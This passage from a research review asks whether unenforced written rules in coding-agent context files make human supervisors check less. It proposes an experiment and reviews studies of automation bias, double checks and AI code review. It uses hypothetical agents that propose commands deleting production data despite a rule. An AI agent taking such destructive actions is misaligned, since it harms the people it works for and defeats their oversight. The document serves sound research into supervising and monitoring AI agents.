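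This result is strange because the inspection model implies that people should check more reliable automation less often. The two count losses differently. Bagheri and Jamieson's scale measures the share of failures a person misses, so missing both failures in a ten-minute block counts the same as missing all seven in a block with less reliable automation. The inspection model adds up the damage, so seven missed failures count three and a half times as much as two. The same person can therefore be complacent by Bagheri and Jamieson's scale and correct by the inspection model. For a supervisor protecting a database, the total damage is the better measure because the harm depends on how many deletions get through.

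Bagheri and Jamieson applied their benchmark for optimal monitoring to eye-movement data from 24 people. Those with the reliable automation looked at the gauges too seldom, but they moved closer to the optimum over the sessions. Bagheri and Jamieson took this improvement as evidence against complacency, which should grow with exposure to reliable automation. It could also mean that complacency set in early and wore off.

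Innes-Jones prefers to replace the word by asking whether people perceive a risk and how much of it they tolerate. In the inspection model, a supervisor who estimates q at 0.2% when it is 2% has misperceived the risk, and better information might help. A supervisor who knows q is 2% and skips the inspection anyway is tolerating the risk, perhaps because someone else would bear the loss, and information alone won't change that.

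A randomised comparison of supervisors with and without a written rule can show whether the rule reduces checking, even if nobody knows how much checking is best. Researchers would still need to know the best amount to decide which group was wrong, because the supervisors without a rule may have been checking too much.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The main difficulty in studying this is that a written rule can change the agent's behavior as well as the supervisor's. Researchers can get around this by recording the agent's proposals in advance and showing every participant the same ones. Each participant would work through, say, 100 short tasks, and in each could approve the agent's proposed command, refuse it, or first open the script and look up which database it touches. The tasks should be short and separate because a refusal in one long session would change everything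 that follows, and the recording would no longer fit. Two of the 100 commands would delete production data without looking like deletions at first sight.

The researchers would assign participants at random to four groups.

| Group | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| No rule | A context file with only formatting and testing conventions |
| Reminder | The same file, and a note asking the supervisor to watch for deletions of production data |
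| Rule | The same file with the line "never delete production data" added |
| Labelled rule | The same file and added line, and a note that no software enforces the line |

Comparing the rule group with the no-rule group gives the total effect of a visible rule. That total could be close to zero even if the rule reassures people, because the rule also reminds them of the danger, which could make them check more. The reminder group helps to separate these two effects, since its members learn about the danger without learning that anyone has told the agent to avoid it.

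The researchers should count inspections separately from caught deletions. Bagheri and Jamieson found that people's eye movements improved while their detection of failures stayed poor, so one measure can't replace the other. Inspections also give far more data, because every participant makes 100 decisions about whether to inspect. If each participant faced a single deletion and the catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, a study would need about 80 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference.

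Researchers can use pay as a benchmark for whether inspecting was worthwhile. For example, they could deduct one unit of pay for each minute participants spend inspecting and 240 for each deletion they let through, then use the measured catch rate to calculate whether inspecting was worth the deduction. Participants should also estimate how many of the commands were violations, but only at the end, because asking earlier might prompt them to check.

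The timing of any drop in checking would help show whether it came from experience with the agent or from the written rule. Complacency learned from success should grow over the session in all four groups, while reassurance from a rule should appear in the first few tasks. The researchers could vary when the deletions occur, so that some participants see one early and others only after many tasks without a problem. Giving half of each group a second, simultaneous task would test the attentional account. To test for risk compensation, the researchers could let participants choose at the end how many agents to run next and which credentials to give them.

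None of this measures how the rule affects the agent. To measure that, the researchers would have to run the agent many times with and without the rule and combine the two sets of results, as in the table of costs above.

The labelled group's results matter most for designing a remedy. If this group checks as much as the reminder group while the rule group checks less, the problem is a false belief about enforcement, and a plain label may correct it. If it checks as little as the rule group, the text reassures people even when they know nothing enforces it, and a label won't be enough.

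## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation and trusting a second check

No published experiment seems to compare supervisors of a coding agent with and without a written rule. Psychologists have tested parts of the question on people who watched simulated aircraft instruments, read mammograms or inspected circuit boards. These experiments give strong evidence that busy people monitor automation badly, even when they know it can fail, but much weaker evidence that people check less merely because they have heard of another safeguard.

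### Monitoring while busy with something else

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed high or stayed low throughout for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

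After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were detecting its failures substantially less often than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines had low reliability throughout, so a good record can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people look less at a process once they know what to expect from it, and a change in its reliability makes them look again. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and varying the routine's reliability made no difference.

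A developer who reviews one agent's code while two others are running has similar competing tasks, and many agent sessions last longer than 20 minutes. But Parasuraman and colleagues varied how the automation performed, not what they told people about it, so their result is about trust that people build through experience. In such a set-up, a context file would matter only if it changed how often the agent failed or how much its failure rate varied.

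### What people miss when an aid gives no alert

Comparing two kinds of automation doesn't show how people would have done without any. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, compared undergraduates who had an automated aid with others who had none. The 80 students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

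The flights contained 100 scored events. The aid was right about 88 of them, gave no alert for six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told participants that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
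| 6 where the aid gave no alert | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 where the aid gave a wrong instruction | about 6 (by subtraction) | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

People without the aid almost never missed the six unannounced events, whereas people with it missed an average of 2.44 (omission errors). People with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Skitka reports 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, but 2.44 misses out of six gives 59%.

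The aid was still useful overall. People using it gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed. If every event matters equally, they are better off with the aid. If mistakes on those twelve events are more than about 1.8 times as harmful as mistakes on the rest, they are better off without it. A developer faces a similar choice with an agent that handles hundreds of routine commands well and occasionally proposes one that would destroy data.

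These participants underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still missed two in five of the events it failed to announce. Correcting a person's beliefs about a safeguard may therefore not be enough to make them check. In the proposed experiment, some supervisors see a note saying that no software enforces the rule. They could believe the note and still watch deletions no more closely.

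In the experiment, an event occurred about every 40 seconds and the aid announced nearly all of them, so participants could get into a routine of waiting for the announcement. A context file makes no announcements, so the result applies better to a classifier such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, where people can take the absence of a refusal as a sign that a command is safe.

Questionnaires after the flights give some support to diffusion of responsibility. Participants who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered after making the errors, so some may have been explaining their behavior in hindsight. Participants who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka describes the reverse, that people who found the aid more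 reliable made fewer errors, but the negative correlation in the results doesn't support that reading. The direction of causation is also unclear, because someone who checks the gauges will both avoid errors and notice more of the aid's mistakes.

A second experiment by Skitka tested whether another person would help. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a pilot flew and pressed the buttons while a co-pilot helped to monitor. Across the experiment, participants on average missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The pairs did not do significantly better than the students working alone. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The result therefore suggests that a team shouldn't count a colleague who is busy with other work as a full second check on an agent, but it doesn't show that an attentive second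 person is useless.

### Which findings hold up, and whether expertise protects

The loss of attention doesn't appear in every simulation. In one simulated air-traffic task, people whose computer aid flagged conflicts between aircraft detected the conflicts it missed no less efficiently than people without an aid. But researchers have repeatedly found omission and commission errors in different fields. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies with a focus on healthcare and found that, as in Skitka's first experiment, decision support usually improves performance overall but also introduces new errors.

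Error rates vary so much between studies that no single rate is worth applying to coding agents. Among the aviation studies that Goddard and colleagues cover, two found more commission errors than omission errors, while another found omission errors in 55% of cases and no commission errors. People who were more confident in their own judgement tended to rely less on the software.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency. Its evidence includes a 1998 study in which pilots with about 440 hours of flight experience detected more automation failures than non-pilots, although both groups showed complacency. In a 2005 simulation, considerably fewer experienced air-traffic controllers noticed a conflict between aircraft when their conflict-warning device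 failed than when they had been working without it.

Professional pilots also misjudged how they would behave. In one simulator study that the review describes, pilots received a mistaken automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine because of such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. A developer who sincerely says they never rely on CLAUDE.md could be mistaken in the same way.

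The clearest figures on expertise come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
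|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others but still got more than half of the cases wrong. Experience doesn't always help even this much. In an earlier aviation study, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Wrong advice from language models may have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which physicians who used a current model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

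The radiology result applies most directly to specific statements by a coding agent, such as "this table is unused". An experienced database administrator is more likely than a beginner to doubt that statement, but may well accept it. A rule in a context file contains no such statements, so the experiments on omission errors are more relevant to it. Expertise protects less reliably against omission errors, because being able to understand a script doesn't help a supervisor who hasn't opened it.

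### Knowing that another person checks

None of these experiments separates the effect of a safeguard's performance from the effect of knowing that it exists. Research on double checks comes closer. Social loafing is putting less effort into a task as part of a team than one would alone. If merely knowing about a second check causes it, a written rule might have a similar effect on supervisors who regard the rule as a check.

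Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested how sharing an inspection with a partner affects effort, using a simplified mammogram-reading task. Participants searched 320 noisy images for a letter E, moving the mouse to bring one small area at a time into focus. Only one image in ten contained a target. About 20 people worked alone, about 20 believed a partner would search the same images after them, and about 20 believed a partner had already done so. Nobody saw a partner's results, and both members of a team knew that the researchers would evaluate only their combined performance.

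Knowing about the partner did not reduce effort. The three groups searched between 87% and 90% of the image area and did not differ significantly in the time they took. In each block of 80 images, which contained nine targets, people working alone found 3.58 on average, those who expected a second search found 4.47, and those who followed a first search found 4.10. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they are the opposite of what social loafing would produce. Together, two partners found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the roughly 65% expected from two people working independently.

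In a second experiment, Cymek showed the second inspector scripted marks that seemed to come from the first inspector. The marks correctly identified every target in the first three blocks, then stopped in the last block, leaving nine targets for the second inspector to find unaided.

| Role | Time per image | False alarms in the whole session | Targets found in the last block (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
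| Alone | 7.62 seconds | 1.58 | 3.21 |
| First inspector | 8.89 seconds | 3.84 | 4.00 |
| Second inspector, with marks | 7.02 seconds | 0.42 | 3.05 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time per image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also found about as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone. The gap between the two partners may exist largely because first inspectors tried harder, knowing someone would see their marks. A developer might likewise try harder on review comments that a colleague will read, but a context file doesn't provide an audience.

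With groups this small, both experiments could detect only large differences, so a modest drop in effort could have gone unnoticed. Their results do fit a pattern in the earlier studies that Cymek reviews:

- In a simulated chemical plant, people who had other tasks to do put just as much effort into quality control when they knew only that a partner was checking too. They substantially reduced it when they could see the results of a highly reliable partner who had checked first.
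- People checking a document for errors spent less time and missed more after a highly reliable reviewer had been through it, but not after a less reliable one.
- In another simulated plant, where two people monitored the automation at the same time, each checked it less than a person working alone. In one of two studies, the pair together checked no more of its decisions than one person did.

People in these studies mostly relaxed after seeing that a partner performed well, not merely after learning that they had one. The exception was simultaneous monitoring, where sharing the job was enough to make people relax. That finding is a concern for teams in which two developers watch the same agent, but it is less relevant to a single developer with a context file.

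Another experiment from the same review varied the description of a safeguard. Participants searched ultrasound images of a copper component for cracks and other flaws after someone else had inspected them. The researchers told half of them that the first inspector was a highly experienced colleague and the other half only that it was another person. In both groups, the first inspector had found only 66% of the flaws. Participants who were told about an experienced colleague detected as many flaws as the others. Cymek suggests that seeing the colleague's mistakes mattered more than the description.

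This is the best evidence against the idea that a reassuring statement makes people check less. But participants could discover within minutes that the statement was misleading, because the experienced colleague had missed a third of the flaws. Violations of a written guardrail may be far rarer. If 0.2% of an agent's actions are violations and an inspection catches half of them, a supervisor who inspects 100 actions has only about a 10% chance of seeing one, so the reassurance could last for weeks.

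Telling a supervisor that the agent has instructions never to delete production data also suggests that there will be fewer deletions to find, whereas telling an inspector that a colleague will look at the same image doesn't make a flaw in it any less likely. Even a supervisor with no tendency to leave work to others could therefore reasonably check less after hearing about the rules. The null results on social loafing count against loafing as an explanation of how rules might reduce checking, but not against the explanation that rules lower the supervisor's estimate of the risk.

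### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, replaced the human partner with a machine. They asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other group watched an industrial robot arm move a camera over a tray of boards, then saw red marks that supposedly came from the robot. The researchers had placed the marks themselves, and the robot didn't inspect anything.

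The task had four blocks of 80 pictures, and each block contained 24 defects. The marks showed every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last. Students working with the robot found 3.30 of these five on average, compared with 4.23 for students working alone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of the boards they searched or how long they took. Both groups reported working hard and feeling responsible for the task.

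Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes similar cases, where people opened information that would have shown them the automation was wrong and still made the error. If supervisors of coding agents do this, the number of diffs they opened would overstate how much they checked.

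The result is weaker evidence than it first appears. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. On a two-sided test, the test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.067, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also recruited the two groups through separately advertised studies, one about working with robots and one about visual inspection, so different kinds of students may have signed up for each.

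Even if the difference is real, it may not come only from believing that the robot had checked the boards. By the last block, students with the robot had also seen it mark 72 defects in a row without a miss. Over the same 240 pictures, students working alone had been finding defects themselves, so they had more practice and more reason to expect another. People tend to miss rare targets simply because they are rare, a well-known problem in baggage screening. An experiment with two robot groups, one that saw the robot mark every defect and one that was only told it had inspected the boards, would separate these explanations.

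The size of the difference still helps show when such a loss would matter. Students working alone missed 15% of the five defects, and students with the robot missed 34%. If the robot had been real and the students had accepted all its correct marks, the two together would still have missed fewer than two of 96 defects, whereas students working alone missed about a fifth.

A written rule has to be useful in a different way, by making the agent attempt fewer violations. If the rule caused supervisors to miss 34% of violations rather than 15%, it would have to prevent at least 55% of attempts to keep more violations from getting through. If it only halved the attempts, slightly more would get through than without the rule.

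### Reassuring names and protective equipment

People sometimes take the name of a document as a promise about its contents. The Pew Research Center found in 2014 that about half of American internet users believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects about them confidential. A privacy policy only has to describe what the company does with the information, which may include selling it. A supervisor who sees a section headed "Safety rules" in AGENTS.md could similarly assume that the rules are enforced. But the survey didn't measure whether the belief made people less careful with their data, so it isn't evidence of complacency.

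In a 2016 experiment on risk compensation, Gamble and Walker found that adults wearing a bicycle helmet took more risks in a computer gambling game than adults wearing a baseball cap. The researchers had told both groups that the headgear was there to hold an eye tracker. A helmet can't protect against losing a game, so it resembles a written rule that has no effect on the agent. This is a single laboratory result, however, and a 2019 review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues found little to no support for a link between bicycle helmet use and risky behavior.

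Risk compensation is therefore a weak basis for predicting that written guardrails will make developers reckless. The helmet studies don't test the somewhat different case of a developer who deliberately gives an agent more access in the false belief that the rules make it safe.

### The untested comparison

There also seems to be no published experiment on AI systems more generally that tells only some users about a safeguard and measures how closely each group checks the output. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests that the fluent, assured language of generative models may make automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The same concern applies to the assured language of a context file.

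The existing experiments suggest that if someone runs the comparison with coding agents, supervisors with a second task will become worse at catching violations within the first half hour, with or without a rule, provided the agent behaves consistently. Any additional effect of the rule is likely to be small and could be zero. An experiment with 20 people per group, as Cymek used, would probably miss it.

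The result could depend on how often the agent breaks the rule. If a fifth of its commands did, participants would soon learn to ignore the reassurance, as the people searching for flaws in the copper component seem to have done. With two violations in 100 commands, most participants would work for a long time before seeing one, which is closer to a developer's normal week.

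## Experiments with programmers reviewing an agent's code

A programmer reviewing an agent's code often has passing tests as well as a written rule. A passing test is better evidence than a line in CLAUDE.md because software has run the code and checked the result. But tests also have gaps, and a supervisor who forgets this may stop looking too soon. Nobody has run a complacency experiment on written guardrails, so the studies closest to a supervisor's real work are those of people reviewing code that has passed its tests.

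### Silent defects behind a passing check

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. Participants asked a coding agent to write a function, and the agent put its code straight into their file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the brief, which listed all the requirements. Before submitting the function, they had to get it through automated checks whose test cases were hidden. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

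Each participant had six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which is an error that the available checks don't catch. In the remaining two, it contained a cruder error that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the error.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome (39%).

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
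|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Lists each member for only one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
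| Merge tags regardless of capitals | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again while sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total members' bills | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The rate varied so much between tasks that a different set of six defects could easily have averaged 20% or 60%, so the 39% is not an estimate of how often developers catch errors in general.

Skill in Python seemed to help programmers resolve silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference.

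### Where the checking stopped

The researchers traced what each participant did before handing in code with a silent defect. In the billing task, for example, the function had to add up a gym member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds as if they were cancelled charges. The simplest way to expose this defect is to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

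| How far the participant got | Cases, all tasks | What this would mean in the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 | Handing in the code as soon as it passed |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 | Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check" its code |
| Tested a real risk, but a different one | 5 | Entering a cancelled charge |
| Produced revealing evidence but didn't recognise it | 5 | Entering a charge and an equal refund, and accepting a total above zero |
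| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | Seeing that refunds had no effect, and handing in code that still got them wrong |
| Resolved the defect | 28 | Correcting the treatment of refunds |

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so few simply trusted the pass. But in 34 of the 43 failures they never produced any evidence that could have exposed the defect. When they had such evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. The main difficulty was knowing what to test. Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, so most people who missed a defect faced one that was harder to think of than a refund.

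Similarly, a supervisor who opens "scripts/cleanup.py" to look for deletions has to suspect that the script might reach the production database, find the address it uses, recognise that address and stop the command. A written rule that names the danger may not do much to prompt that suspicion, because the participants also had written requirements in front of them, and many never tested the one that mattered.

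These results also make it hard to measure supervision by counting actions, because nearly everyone would appear to have checked in a log of test runs and messages. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish people who resolved a defect from those who missed it, and eye movements and heart measurements did not do so reliably. People who resolved a defect spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8), but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

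### Confidence without detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had failed to resolve a silent defect. Those who had resolved one were only about 0.2 points more confident in the first round of tasks and 0.3 points more confident in the second.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. A manager might learn more by asking a developer "did you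 check this more or less than usual?" than by asking "are you sure it works?" But participants gave the ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may make people feel that they were thorough.

Programmers were similarly confident when judging assertions in a larger experiment. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition doesn't hold, for example that a list is in order. Some researchers have proposed that developers review short assertions instead of reading all the code an AI system writes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, a series of functions, each with an assertion about its output. The programmers recognised 73.9% of correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence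 averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, whether or not they were right.

These rates imply that human review adds little when most assertions are already correct. In a hypothetical set of 900 correct and 100 incorrect assertions, reviewers would accept 665 of the correct ones and 51 of the incorrect ones. The share of correct assertions would rise from 90% before review to 93% among those accepted. Reviewers would also reject 284 assertions, about five-sixths of them correct.

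The same difficulty arises when an agent writes an enforced safeguard. A developer who asks the agent for a hook that blocks deletions has to judge whether a short piece of code works. If the developer wrongly accepts the hook, the harness will run it as written and let some deletions through.

Programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud as they each judged five assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, they worked through an example that would make it fail, much as entering a refund exposes the billing defect. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included 7 of their 11 mistakes.

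Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience, knowledge of Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* found that skill made a difference. Skill may help people devise tests more than it helps them judge a line of logic by reading it, but the groups of beginners and advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were so small that its result may be due to chance.

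In part of the assertion experiment, the researchers showed some assertions with a comment in plain English and others without one. Accurate comments did not improve judgement. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made programmers more confident than no comment did (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5), but programmers were less accurate with them (54.3% compared with 62.7%). That drop in accuracy is uncertain, because the only significant difference in accuracy was between incomplete and accurate comments, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

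This comparison with people who saw no text is some evidence that reassuring text can raise confidence without improving judgement. It is not evidence that text makes people check less. Programmers spent longer on assertions with comments than on those without, probably because they had to read the comment and compare it with the code. A line in a context file, unlike a comment, describes what an agent should do, and the supervisor may have no code beside it to compare it with.

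*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who program, found no reliable link between respondents' confidence in their checking and the methods they said they used.

### Overestimating security

Worries about misplaced confidence in AI-written code date back to earlier tools that suggested code but didn't run anything. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study had 47 participants and used a version of OpenAI's Codex, which was then a code-writing model rather than an agent.

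Most later studies have not found that assistants make code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 developers to build part of a web application with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. The security of the code did not differ significantly between the three groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference but could have missed a small one. The researchers excluded 30 people after assigning them to groups, mostly for using the wrong AI tool or none, which may have made the groups less comparable.

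Jost and colleagues also summarise two smaller studies. Sandoval and colleagues found that students with a coding assistant introduced security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. Asare and colleagues found that participants who used GitHub Copilot wrote more secure code on a harder problem, but found no difference on an easier one. The studies used different models, tasks and participants, so they can't show whether assistants have become safer since the Perry study or whether its result depended on its tasks.

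The evidence that people overestimate the security of their code has held up better. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers complete one task with Copilot and another without it. Both tasks involved code that is easy to write insecurely, such as setting up an encrypted connection that should verify the server's identity. Copilot helped developers write working code but did not significantly improve its security. Many did not recognise that their finished code was insecure, although the researchers had told them in advance that they would assess security. Only two explicitly considered security in their instructions to Copilot.

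An encrypted connection that accepts any server's identity still sends and receives data normally, so running the program doesn't reveal the problem. The developers could easily have concluded that the code was secure because it worked, just as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* may have concluded that the whole function was correct because it passed basic checks.

### After a visible failure

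Dissanayake and colleagues divided their six tasks into two rounds, and showed participants the results of their first three solutions before the second round. Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They improved because more of them recognised the defect (54.3%, up from 30.6%), while the share who did something beyond the required checks stayed at about 92%. Their average confidence on these tasks was almost the same in both rounds (4.17 and 4.09).

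Every participant received the results, so the improvement may have come from practice rather than feedback. The results may also have taught participants about the experiment itself. One participant said that failing a task in the first round suggested "a trap in the questions" and led to more thorough checking. Developers at work rarely receive such a quick and complete report of the defects they missed.

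Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks that came immediately after one in which the checks failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). This would fit the idea that a failure makes people alert and one success relaxes them again, but the 11 cases came from only six people.

Fading alertness also can't fully explain the 9% rate. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if the effect of a failure only wore off, the rate should fall back to about 39%. The six people may have been less skilled or less careful than the others, or a success after a failure may relax people more than a success alone. The totals in the paper also imply one more resolved defect after a visible failure than these two groups contain. If that defect belongs to the smaller group, the rate rises from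 9% to 18%.

Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure in its round (39% and 40%). This doesn't rule out a lasting effect from visible failures, because half of the "before" cases came from the second round, when participants had already seen a visible failure in the first.

### Warnings and labels

All participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had read that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but they still failed to resolve 43 of the 71 silent defects. This suggests that a disclaimer may not make supervisors cautious enough about a partial safeguard.

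But the experiment can't show whether the warning helped or whether the passing checks made people less careful, because every participant had both. The tasks with visible failures can't serve as a comparison for the effect of passing checks, because they also had more obvious errors, such as a function that returned nothing, and a comment explaining the problem.

The warning also gave participants little help with the step where most of them failed. Participants learned from it that the checks were incomplete, but not which requirements they had missed. A note that no software enforces the rule "never delete production data" would identify the rule that needs attention, but the supervisor would still have to work out which commands might break it. Participants had also read their warning shortly before they started, whereas a developer may have read a tool's disclaimer months ago.

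The set-up may have encouraged people to stop reviewing early. They could move on only after the checks passed, so a pass served as permission to continue, whatever their instructions were. Mistakes also had few consequences for them, and one participant said the tasks did not seem important enough to justify more effort. In the inspection model, the loss L was small, so stopping early may have been sensible. But low stakes don't explain the confidence ratings, because someone who knowingly skips checks to save effort has no reason to be highly confident in the result.

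Two other experiments kept the code the same and varied what reviewers were told, though about the code's author rather than a safeguard. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which had planted bugs. Randomly assigned labels described the author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. Only the seniority label biased reviewers' ratings.

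*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used human-written Python code from before October 2021 and added faults to it. Headers attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Eye tracking showed that reviewers spent more time on these passages but did not scrutinise them differently.

A short statement about the author's rank can therefore change how people rate code. In the copper experiment, by contrast, inspectors found as many flaws whether or not they believed that an experienced colleague had gone first. But the experiments measured different things, and a reviewer can rate a senior colleague's code differently after reading it just as carefully. Neither label was about protection, so the results don't settle whether a written guardrail reduces checking.

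### The effort of checking

Checking an AI system's code takes effort even when the system saves time overall. In *When Help Hurts* (2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues gave 60 people three Python tasks, according to the CHI 2026 map's review. The researchers compared working without AI to three ways of using the same model: suggestions in the editor, a chat window and a structured form of prompting. AI help reduced workload, sped up the work and improved correctness. But stress and fatigue rose over the session, and a measure the researchers call verification load partly accounted for the rise.

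The researchers calculated verification load from failures, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities. They did not assign people to do more or less checking, so the difficulty of the work, rather than the checking, may explain the link to fatigue. The measure also counts pauses as load, but in *Looks Fine to Me*, people who resolved silent defects spent more of their time not typing. A tool designed to minimise verification load might therefore remove some of the thinking that catches errors.

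People may not notice the extra effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read short Java programs, with and without Gemini in a chat window. A small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the students pressed a button as soon as they felt it. They reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had Gemini, which suggests they had less mental capacity to spare, but they did not report a higher workload. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when they could no longer use Gemini.

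The quiz was too easy to show whether the extra effort improved understanding, and the participants were novices. If experienced developers also fail to notice the effort, they may start more agents than they can supervise.

Tests can make code easier to check when people can see what the tests cover. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants who judged AI-written code with an assistant that showed them test cases reported significantly less workload than participants without this help. The researchers suggest that the tests gave people something concrete to reason about and reduced the number of suggestions they had to assess. However, workload was self-reported, and the same kind of self-report missed the extra effort in the experiment with the vibrating motor. Still, supervisors can tell what has been tried when they see a test case, but not when they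 see only that hidden checks passed.

AI assistance may also direct reviewers' attention to the wrong problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI-assisted reviewers report a greater number of minor issues but not of serious defects.

### Planted errors and quick acceptance

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested how attentively 55 programming students reviewed code suggestions. A tool suggested one line at a time, which a student could accept by pressing Tab. The researchers made some suggestions deliberately wrong without telling the students. For example, a student who needed to add one to a counter might see a line that subtracted one. Accepting such a line counted as failing an attention check.

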